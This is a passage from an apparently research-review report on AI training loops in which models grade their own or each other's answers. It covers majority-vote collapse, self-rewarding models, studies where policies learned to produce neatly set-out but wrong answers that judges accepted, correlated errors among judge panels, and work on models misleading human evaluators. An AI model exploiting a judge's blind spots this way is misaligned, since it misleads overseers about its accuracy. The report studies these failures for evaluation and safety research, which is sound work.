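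The harm this does depends on how often the starting majority is right. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 63.6% of the MATH-500 problems before training, 67.8% after training on majority votes, and 67.4% after training on the true answers with GRPO, a standard algorithm. Majority votes therefore worked about as well as true answers on this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also report that majority rewards became less accurate as training went on, and they describe an extreme case in which the policy answers "0" to every mathematics problem and receives full reward. Further training on majority votes would not move a policy out of that state. But their proposition does not show that training leads there, because it treats one question at a time and "0" is rarely the most likely answer to start with. If a policy did drift towards giving the same answer to every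 problem, the cause would have to be the weights shared across questions, which the proof leaves out.

### What exploration can and cannot undo

An obvious response is to reward variety, so that the policy never settles completely. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, work out how strong such a push must be. They model training on a single question with n possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and exploration of strength c pulls the policy towards giving all n answers equal probability. If one answer leads with probability M and the others are equally likely, the two forces balance when

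c = n/(n − 1) · M(1 − M).

With ten possible answers, the right-hand side is 0.10 when all answers are equally likely (M = 0.1). It rises to about 0.28 at M = 0.5, then falls. If c is below 0.10, only policies with one clear leader are stable, and if c is above 0.28, only the uniform policy is. Between these values, both kinds of policy are stable, and the outcome depends on where the policy starts. For a policy to stay spread out, c must exceed 0.18 if its leading answer has 20% of the probability, 0.23 if it has 30%, and 0.28 if it has 50% or more. Preventing a collapse early therefore takes less exploration than undoing one later.

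Below the lower boundary, almost every starting policy collapses to the answer that was most probable at the start, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' proposition. Above the upper boundary, a collapsed policy escapes but ends at the uniform policy, where the correct answer is no more likely than any other. Hwang and Hwang also prove that any exploration that treats all answers alike preserves the order of their probabilities, so a wrong majority may shrink but remains more probable than the correct answer. Exploration can keep the correct answer in the sample, but another mechanism is needed to select it.

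Hwang and Hwang found this trade-off in practice when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 without labels and added a bonus for rare answers. The bonus prevented the collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples. The model's pass@32, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 samples is right, went up, but its pass@1, the chance that a single sample is right, was lower than without the bonus. That exchange might be acceptable to a developer who can reliably choose among samples, but not to one who shows users the first answer.

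The required strength of the bonus also depends on when it is added and on the form of the reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For policies with one leading answer, Hwang and Hwang calculate that a bonus added before this division must have a coefficient above 1/log(G − 1), where G is the group size, or about 0.37 for groups of 16. A bonus added after the division needs a coefficient two to three times as large. With ten answers, groups of 16 and no division, the two boundaries are about 0.09 and 0.24 for the agreement reward but 0.36 and 0.77 for the majority vote, so a setting tuned for one reward can fail completely for the other. Raising the sampling temperature, a common way to get more varied outputs, changes how fast the policy collapses but not whether it does.

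All of this concerns policies that reward their own agreement. In the A, B and C example, exploration would keep some correct answers in the sample, which would help if better labellers arrived later, but the existing labellers would still prefer C.

### Why a stable point need not be a good one

Wolf and colleagues connect their loop to the theory of performative prediction, which shows how retraining can converge on the wrong solution. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

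A performatively stable model, which retraining leaves unchanged, need not be performatively optimal. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data its own use would produce. Retraining searches for a stable model because each round fits the data that the previous model generated.

A biased coin, with numbers added for this report, shows how the two can differ. A visible feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The actual probability is 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so the prediction affects the coin's bias. Each retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ. Starting from zero, θ goes to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and settles at 0.25. The predicted probabilities then match the actual ones exactly, and the average squared error is 0.1875. Yet θ = 0.333 would give a lower error of 0.1833, because an exaggerated prediction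 makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Repeated retraining from 0.333 would still bring θ back to 0.25.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. They also show that stable and optimal points lie no further apart than 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss can change with the data. So when changing the model moves the data only slightly, retraining ends up close to the best available model.

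This is limited reassurance for an evaluator, because "best" here means best at predicting labels. In the coin example, the optimal model does better by making the coin more predictable, which was not the goal. Similarly, the average squared error of the judge in the table, measured against individual accept-or-reject labels, falls from 0.137 after round 2 to 0.129 after round 4, because the labellers agree more about C than about A. Over the same two rounds, the share of correct answers falls from 0.29 to 0.05. A performative optimum would not prevent this, because it is defined by the same error measure.

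Research on coevolutionary learning, in which two or more learners improve by competing or working with each other, describes this problem. Researchers had long hoped that game-playing programs would keep improving as each became a slightly harder opponent for the rest. Often the programs stalled at a modest level that none could gain by leaving alone, which researchers called a mediocre stable state. Programs can reach this state by colluding, even if neither intends to. Two programs might fall into a dull pattern of play that gives each an acceptable score, and either one would lower its own score by changing alone.

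Sklar, Blair and Pollack (1998), in *Co-evolutionary Learning*, applied the idea to human students and software tutors that learn from each other, where collusion can also make learning fail. If a tutor program earns credit whenever a student answers correctly, it can settle on easy questions. Both then get full credit, but the student learns little. An evaluator that earns credit for matching its labels and a policy that earns credit for high scores can end up in the same position when the labels are lenient. Performative prediction treats the policy as part of the environment, and its only criterion is whether the evaluator fits. The coevolutionary account gives each side its own incentive, so it suggests changing what the evaluator gets credit for, which more retraining does not do.

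### When the loop cycles instead of settling

Some loops never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give a minimal example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts 1/2 or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. There is no stable point, and retraining never reaches the best prediction, 1/2. This happens because the data respond abruptly to the model's prediction, and reinforcement learning can also produce abrupt responses.

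Retraining can fail to converge however weakly the data respond to the model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is a straight line, so each retraining sends the model to one end of its range, and it flips between 1 and −1. They note that adding a quadratic penalty to the loss can restore convergence.

Forgetting is a more realistic way for a cycle to arise. In the invented example, suppose the developers restart the policy in every round and train each judge on only the latest labels. The first judge overrates B, so B takes 56% of the output. The second judge learns from those outputs and scores B at 0.20, and B almost vanishes. The third judge's training labels then include no examples of B. If its score for B drifts back to the original 0.90, the restarted policy returns to B at once, and the share of correct answers alternates between 0.23 and 0.52. Keeping the old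 labels would stop this. The cycle also depends on the score drifting back, which need not happen. When Wolf and colleagues used only the latest comparisons and restarted the policy, the first round's collapse had not recurred by the fourth.

Cycles are also common in games where no strategy beats all others, such as rock, paper, scissors. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) attributes cycling and forgetting in coevolution to the lack of a reference that is stable but still improves. A learner's score and even its rank can change drastically as its opponents change, so progress within one round may mean little. An evaluator can produce the same pattern if fixing one error brings back an older one. For example, a penalty for long answers can make it overrate curt ones, and the next correction can bring the long ones back.

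A cycle is the easier of the two outcomes to notice. In the forgetting example, the labellers' acceptance rate swings between 0.47 and 0.82 from one round to the next. In the loop that settles on C, it stays between 0.84 and 0.85 from round 2 on, while the correct answers disappear.

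## What happens when the loop has no outside labels?

Many attempts to run the loop without a separate labeller build on *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Yuan and colleagues first trained Llama 2 70B to follow instructions, using 3,200 human-written answers, and to grade answers, using 1,630 examples selected because their grades agreed with human rankings. The model then supplied its own labels by writing four answers to each new prompt and grading each one out of 5. They trained it to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

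Two rounds of this training doubled the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The model also became slightly better at grading, as its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. The human grading examples had raised that agreement much more, from 65.1% to 78.7%. The loop still had some outside input, because a different model, Claude 2, compared checkpoints to decide when to stop training.

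Less encouragingly, the answers more than doubled in average length, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The researchers preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but they left open whether the model could be hacking its own reward. A win rate on open-ended prompts can't settle that, because those prompts have no answer key to show how many highly graded answers were bad.

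### A model that grades its own mathematics

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran the loop on problems with an answer key but kept the key out of training. Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions. The same model then read each answer with its working and scored it from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as accepted. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and used DPO to train the model to prefer the accepted ones. Most runs had two such iterations.

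On 1,319 test questions, averaged over three random seeds, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.209 to 0.202. In runs of five iterations, checked on 128 questions, the pass rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy was still flat.

One model was both policy and judge, so training might have made it a more lenient judge. To check, Zhou had the untrained model grade wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the answers had changed. The later wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average and neatly set out, but the arithmetic was wrong. Judges from other model families accepted many of them too. Most of the effect Zhou measured therefore came from the policy adapting to a blind spot the judge already had.

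### Where the gap comes from

The judge–truth gap is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. Let a be the policy's accuracy, FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR (the false-negative rate) the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − FNR) correct answers and (1 − a)FPR wrong ones. Subtracting a from the sum gives

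gap = (1 − a) · FPR − a · FNR.

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. Zhou gives detailed error rates after training for the mildest of the three seeds, where the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of correct ones. With the average accuracy of 0.202, the same formula gives a gap of 0.716, a little below the three-seed average of 0.735.

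More than two-thirds of the final gap existed before any training. The judge was poor at this task from the start, and training added about 0.23 to the gap.

Before training, about 72% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong, as were 97% of those it rejected. These rates suggest that, if the training questions resembled the test questions, most training pairs contained two wrong answers and the model was mainly learning which kind of wrong answer the judge accepts.

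Since FPR cannot exceed 1, the gap, which is how much the judge overstates accuracy, cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of wrong answers. This ceiling follows from arithmetic, so an experiment cannot falsify it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. An experiment can show how close training comes to the ceiling. The ceilings below use the accuracy before training, which hardly changed in the runs with short answers.

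| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short answers | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, short answers | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, full reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

With full reasoning, the gap was only 0.086, mainly because few answers were wrong. The judge still accepted more than half of the wrong ones, although this result comes from a single seed. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the policy did not hack the judge. The gap was negative because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

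To test whether the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, Zhou repeated the training with the same data and algorithm but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap moved by less than 0.01. In the matching run on the judge's verdicts, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy did not improve, so DPO by itself did not cause the inflation. But the training was light, since even perfect labels added only 3 points. The flat accuracy in the main experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a model can't learn mathematics from its own verdicts.

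Low accuracy did not always lead to inflation. Zhou ran the loop with a second model, Gemma-3-12B, five times from the same starting point with different random seeds. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two. In the three inflated runs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, and the share of outputs that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Since the judge accepted more than 80% of all outputs in these runs, at least a fifth of outputs must have been accepted despite being cut off. Qwen's accepted errors had become shorter, so the two models seem to have learned different exploits. A Llama model that accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start showed a weaker effect, as one would expect if training mostly amplifies errors that the judge already accepts.

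### Was the policy too handicapped to matter?

The main objection to Zhou's headline result is that the policy could have done much better. Zhou turned off its reasoning mode and told it to return only a short structured answer. The same model got 93% of the test problems right when it had to solve them itself before checking answers. The judge was also limited to at most 256 tokens per verdict. The gap of 0.735 therefore comes from a set-up that few developers would choose for grade-school mathematics, in which the policy couldn't work through the problems and the judge had little room to do so.

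Zhou defends suppressing the reasoning as a way to lower accuracy while keeping the task the same, and argues that harder tasks lower it without suppression. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, with its reasoning switched on, write programs for 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. The model judged its own programs, and hidden unit tests gave the true result. With one candidate per problem, the judge passed programs at a rate 0.20 higher than the tests did. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap grew to 0.588, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

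Another model had a gap of 0.348 when choosing among 16 of its own answers on 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. This figure is rough because about a third of the answers had no readable final result. Among the 300 complete and readable answers, the gap without selection was 0.14.

These results show that a model can be inaccurate and overrate itself while reasoning normally. But both involve selection against a fixed judge, with no training. Difficulty alone doesn't produce a large gap. On the harder problems of the MATH benchmark, Qwen3-4B got 64% right with full reasoning, and its gap before training was 0.086. Zhou reports no run that combines training, full reasoning and a task on which the policy is usually wrong. Such a run would answer the objection. This combination matters in practice because some self-improvement systems search for tasks that the policy does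 badly on.

### Why majority votes often work better

Label-free training can also succeed, and the best evidence comes from majority voting. Zhang and colleagues proved that voting locks in the most common answer, but their proof treats each question separately. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) studied whole batches in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*.

Each training step adds up the updates from many questions and applies the total to one set of weights. Wilson and colleagues found that at practical batch sizes, a question's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The effect of wrong votes depends on whether their errors share a direction. If a fraction ε of B questions have wrong votes and their errors point in unrelated directions, the total error grows like √(εB) while the useful signal grows like B, so the signal dominates in a large enough batch.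 If the errors share a direction, the total error also grows in proportion to B, and a larger batch doesn't reduce it relative to the signal.

In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within measurement error. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but by a first-order estimate the update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the true labels preserved the update's direction, but flipping the same share systematically, by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct, destroyed it.

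A learned reward model also fell measurably short, because it favours the same kind of answer on every question. This may explain why Zhou's loop went wrong so quickly. A judge that accepts neat but wrong working makes a similar mistake across questions, whereas wrong votes on two unrelated problems have little in common. Wilson and colleagues did not test a judge like Zhou's, so this explanation is a conjecture.

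Their comparison also leaves out questions on which all 16 samples earned the same true reward (92 of the 256 in the main batch). When every sample is wrong, training on true answers produces no update, but majority voting still rewards the most common mistake. The agreement holds for single steps, but over a full run, training on true answers ended ahead.

Over longer runs, the errors seem to build up. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement consistently improved performance and then damaged it. The timing of the decline depended mainly on the starting model. They also report early evidence that a model can avoid the decline by verifying its own answers on tasks where checking is easier than solving. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) traced the decline to the labels, which became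 less and less accurate before performance collapsed, and found that removing the wrong labels stabilised training.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why a model might end up giving the same answer to every problem, which Zhang and colleagues' proof could not explain. A change to the weights that moves all answers the same way, such as a bias towards a particular number, is rewarded on every problem at once, while a change that affects only one problem is rewarded only on that problem. Training did not collapse when the researchers removed this shared direction from the updates, but it did when they put it back. Collapse was also more severe with more training problems, which fits an earlier finding that training was stable on up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking on 512 or more.

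### Labels that depend on how an answer was made

An essay or a travel plan has no final answer to vote on. For such tasks, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses three models. A Challenger writes tasks and gets a higher reward when the Solver does badly on them. The Solver answers the tasks, and the Judge, a reward model, scores the answers. In each iteration, the Challenger and the Solver train against the current Judge, and then the Judge trains on new pairs of answers.

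To avoid training the Judge on its own verdicts, Chu and colleagues label each pair of answers by how the answers were produced. In half of the pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other half, the Challenger splits the task into a few parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

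Either rule could mislabel a given pair, so Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers as a check. Claude agreed with 87.9% of the Solver-over-Challenger labels in the first iteration and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both. For the combined answers, agreement was only 21.1% in the first iteration, but it passed 50% in the fourth and later reached 70 to 80%. With equal numbers of both kinds of label, Claude agreed with only about 55% of the Judge's first labels, barely better than chance. Most of the early mistakes favoured the combined answers.

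Even so, the Judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark whose labels come from outside the loop, rose from 92.61% to 93.95% over the run. On the hardest pairs, in which the better answer has the plainer style, it rose from 85.08% to 89.85%, which removed about a third of the errors. If the Judge had been learning to share the Solver's bias towards polished answers, its accuracy on these pairs should have fallen, so this is good evidence that the loop did not simply reinforce a bias towards style. It is weaker evidence that the Solver couldn't exploit the Judge, because the reward model that Hong and colleagues' policy exploited also kept a good benchmark score.

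Retraining the Judge produced larger gains than keeping it frozen. On 11 benchmarks with checkable answers, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 44.9 to 54.4 with the retrained Judge and to 52.7 with the frozen one. On three open-ended benchmarks, which other AI models graded, it rose from 9.6 to 20.8 with the retrained Judge and to 16.4 with the frozen one. The version with the frozen Judge levelled off after about three iterations, while the full system improved through all ten. With a smaller Llama policy, the full system gained only 1.9 points on the checkable benchmarks and 0.35 on the open-ended ones.

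Retraining the Judge helped, but the frozen Judge alone accounts for 7.8 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable tasks. That Judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preference data that people and AI models had curated together. Chu and colleagues' initial Judge had therefore already learned from many human labels, although they added none during the loop. They also used the benchmark scores to choose the final checkpoint.

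### Is the newer answer the better one?

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* labels answers by whether they came from the policy before or after an update. After each update, the old and new policies answer the same prompts, and the reward model learns to prefer the new policy's answers. This assumes that the update improved the answers. But the policy was trained to score well under the existing reward model, so the change may partly reflect that model's errors.

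The invented example with answers A (correct) and B (visibly flawed) shows how these labels can repeat an old error. Consider the pairs in which one policy wrote A and the other wrote B. With the first judge's scores and the same update rule (λ = 0.05), the odds that the new policy wrote the B answer are

exp((r(B) − r(A)) / λ) = exp(0.10 / 0.05) ≈ 7.4 to 1.

The rule therefore labels B as better in 88% of these pairs, whereas the judge's own scores implied only 52.5%. Under this idealised update, the labels contain only an exaggerated form of the judge's old preference. Real training follows the formula only loosely, so the new answers may also reflect knowledge that the policy had and the reward model lacked. Any improvement in the reward model would probably have to come from that knowledge.

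Both of the method's safeguards rely on the existing reward model. The method discards pairs in which that model scores the new answer much lower than the old one, and it keeps the policy checkpoint that wins most often according to that model. The convergence proof assumes that the labels are unbiased, which is the assumption in doubt here.

The assumption failed in one of the paper's own experiments. In the last of four training iterations, the reward model still preferred the new policy's answers 57.7% of the time, but the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, fell from 44.9% to 40.3%. The method stops when the reward model's preference for the new policy drops below 60%, so it would have rejected this update. That rule worked here because the reward model's preference had weakened, but it would not stop a policy that had found an exploit that the reward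 model scored highly.

Another AI judge, GPT-4, measured the main gains. With the full method, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated DPO with a fixed reward model. On a second benchmark of harder prompts, it rose from 20.6% to 38.4%. GPT-4 was independent of the training, but it might share some of the reward model's preferences.

Results were more mixed on tests with fixed answers. On RewardBench, another benchmark for reward models, average accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. All of the net gain came from the reasoning category, which rose from 86.4% to 95.7%. The policy improved from 51.6% to 55.2% on TruthfulQA, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.2% to 70.7%. Repeated DPO with the fixed reward model lowered GSM8K accuracy slightly more, to 69.7%, so updating the reward model probably did not cause the fall.

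## Do different judges, and people, miss the same errors?

When a judge has a blind spot, developers can replace it or add more judges and take a vote. Either remedy works only if the other judges reject the wrong answers that the original judge accepts.

Zhou tested this by having other models grade the answers that Qwen3-4B wrote before and after training on its own verdicts. The table shows the seed with the smallest effect of the three.

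| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Correct answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% | 64% |

The training had rewarded only answers that Qwen3-4B accepted, yet every other judge also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards. The policy had therefore learned more than how to exploit errors peculiar to Qwen3-4B. Llama's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose least, by 9 points, but Llama also rejected about a third of the correct answers. After training, the panel could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, accepting 64% of the former and 55% of the latter. Averaged over all three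 seeds, it accepted 65% of wrong answers.

The runs with Gemma as the policy allow a cleaner comparison, because only some of them inflated the judge's pass rate. Learning to exploit the judge, rather than training alone, made Gemma's errors more convincing to another model. Qwen3-4B, which graded answers from three of these runs, accepted 35% of Gemma's wrong answers before Gemma was trained. After training, it accepted 62% and 64% in the two runs where Gemma had learned to exploit its own judge, and 31% in the run where it had not.

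Zhou also put other judges inside the training loop. With Llama as the only judge, Qwen3-4B ended with a judge–truth gap of 0.40, compared with 0.61 when it judged itself on the same 128 questions. Llama's readiness to reject answers may explain some of that improvement. When the reward required all three families to accept, the share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. However, Qwen3-14B is from the same family as one of the panel's judges, so a judge from a fourth family would have been a stronger test.

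### What a vote can and cannot remove

If three judges each accept half of all wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three will accept a given wrong answer with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%.

Now suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each judge accepts a plausible one with probability 0.8 and an implausible one with probability 0.2. Each judge still accepts half of the wrong answers, but all three accept (0.8³ + 0.2³)/2 = 26% of them. The correlation between any two judges' verdicts is 0.36. Zhou measured correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between the three families on the wrong answers after training.

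If training then makes every wrong answer plausible, a panel that must be unanimous accepts 0.8³ = 51% of them, and a majority vote accepts 90%. But the correlation between the judges' verdicts falls to zero, because the answers no longer differ in plausibility and the verdicts differ only by chance. The policy may therefore have already exploited a panel whose votes look independent on its current outputs.

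The three-family panel changed in a similar way. Before training, the panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers, while independent judges with the same false-positive rates would have jointly accepted 24%. After training, the panel accepted 55%, compared with an expected 47% if the judges were independent. The panel accepted more wrong answers because its members individually accepted more, even though their votes moved closer to independence.

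Correlated errors also appear without any training. Zhou had three models judge incorrect programs for LiveCodeBench problems, and the models accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of them. All three accepted the same incorrect program 16% of the time, compared with the 7% expected if their errors were independent.

Zhou gives a general argument that voting cannot remove a blind spot of this kind:

1. Each wrong answer has some level of plausibility, and every judge is at least as likely to accept a more plausible answer as a less plausible one.
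2. Once the plausibility is fixed, the judges' verdicts are independent of each other.
3. The voting rule is monotone, which means that changing one vote from "reject" to "accept" can never turn the panel's acceptance into a rejection. Majority votes, unanimity and positively weighted votes all meet this condition.
4. Making an answer more plausible therefore cannot make the panel less likely to accept it. Where every judge is almost certain to accept, the panel is too.

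This gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A unanimous panel never accepts more wrong answers than its strictest member, and it can accept far fewer if the members' verdicts aren't nearly certain. Ten judges that each independently accept plausible errors with probability 0.8 and correct answers with probability 0.95 would jointly accept only 11% of the errors, but also only 60% of the correct answers.

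The argument fails if some judge's verdict doesn't depend on plausibility, as when a program runs the code or a judge solves the problem before looking at the answer. It also fails if the judges respond to different signals. If one judge rewards tidy working and another checks units, an answer may score well with the first but not the second. The correlations Zhou measured are consistent with a single shared signal, but also with several signals that the judges only partly share.

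Earlier work on ensembles of reward models, which combine scores as Wolf and colleagues did, had pointed to this limit. Zhou cites two papers from 2023, Coste and colleagues' *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and Eisenstein and colleagues' *Helping or Herding?*, as showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. One would expect this if the models in an ensemble learn from the same preference labels. They may disagree about answers unlike any in the labelled data, and taking the lowest score then helps. But they will all have learned any consistent error in the labels.

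### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Zhou's panel had only three members, so their overlap could have been peculiar to those models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined far more models, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models that both answer wrongly choose the same option. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% if models picked wrong options at random. Among 71 models on another, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

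Sharing a company or an architecture raised the rate by only 2 to 8 points. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options tempt almost any test-taker and some leaderboard models were built from others. These objections help explain the overlap, but it can still do harm, because a judge accepts a tempting error whatever makes it tempting.

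Kim and colleagues then used the answers of one model, acting as judge, as the answer key for the others. The judge overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underestimated models more accurate than itself, because it marked correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. If such a judge were used to train a policy, it would reward the mistakes they shared and penalise correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

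Judges also favour models that resemble them when they grade written answers. For Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the measure of similarity was

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would show. They measured similarity on 8,707 multiple-choice questions, then had nine judges grade free-text answers to the same questions from 39 models, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. With accuracy held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

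Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They caution that their findings are correlations. To show that similarity causes a judge to favour a model, researchers would have to make the model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

Similarity also seems to matter when one model supplies another's training labels. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model gained more when the two made less similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Much of the apparent benefit of a dissimilar labeller may therefore come from that difference.

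### How much another judge adds

Newer models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs from RewardBench. The three were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five smaller open-weight models. Using different providers made little difference. Across all six frontier models tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

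A correlation of 0.56 greatly reduces the number of errors a second judge can catch. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors are independent, the second corrects 92% of the first one's errors. With a correlation of 0.56, it corrects only about 40%, and both judges are wrong on about 5% of all pairs instead of 0.6%. Two of the open-weight judges, each wrong about a third of the time, would both be wrong on about 16%. Better judges share fewer errors in total, but a second judge of the same kind corrects a smaller proportion of the first one's errors.

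Survey statisticians use a formula for how many independent votes a correlated panel is worth. With n judges and an average error correlation ρ, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on short reasoning questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

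The panel was right on 72.0% of items in one dataset, and its best member on 71.8%. In two others, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Developers would need labelled examples to identify the best member, but they would also need them to weight the votes by accuracy, which barely helped. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, though the experiment shows only that the correlation rose.

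The effective number measures how much averaging reduces noise, not how accurate a panel is, so a developer who chooses judges only for their independence can end up with a less accurate panel. The three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes, yet their majority was right on 93% of pairs. Ten open-weight judges, made from five models with two prompts each, were equivalent to 3.8 votes on the same pairs but were right on 60%, counting ties as errors.

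Mixing strong and weak judges gave more independent evidence, because the errors of a frontier judge and an open-weight judge had a correlation of only 0.07. A panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges was worth 3.8 independent votes. Its majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three frontier judges' on RewardBench (91.5% against 93.3%), but more accurate on a set of safety comparisons (71.3% against 68.0%). So weaker judges can be worth including when they make different mistakes, although they may outvote better ones.

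These studies measured overlap on answers that no policy had optimised to please the judges, so they probably understate the problem in a training loop. Hossain and colleagues simulated a more targeted failure by reversing the reference labels on pairs where judges with a strong position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a certain position, had supported the other answer. With 20% of the labels reversed, the most they tested, the panel's choice was right only 79% of the time when at least three-quarters of the judges agreed. Yet the correlation between votes had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. As in the example of the exploited panel, low correlation did not mean that the panel was reliable.

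### Do people catch what the judges miss?

Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. But the estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, and the correct label was whatever most of them had chosen. If most people made the same mistake on an item, that mistake counted as the right answer, so the comparison cannot reveal the mistakes that most people share.

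A better test needs tasks with known answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the results. For the questions, 35 evaluators could see the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people could read in that time. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

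Training barely improved correctness, but it made people more likely to accept wrong outputs:

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
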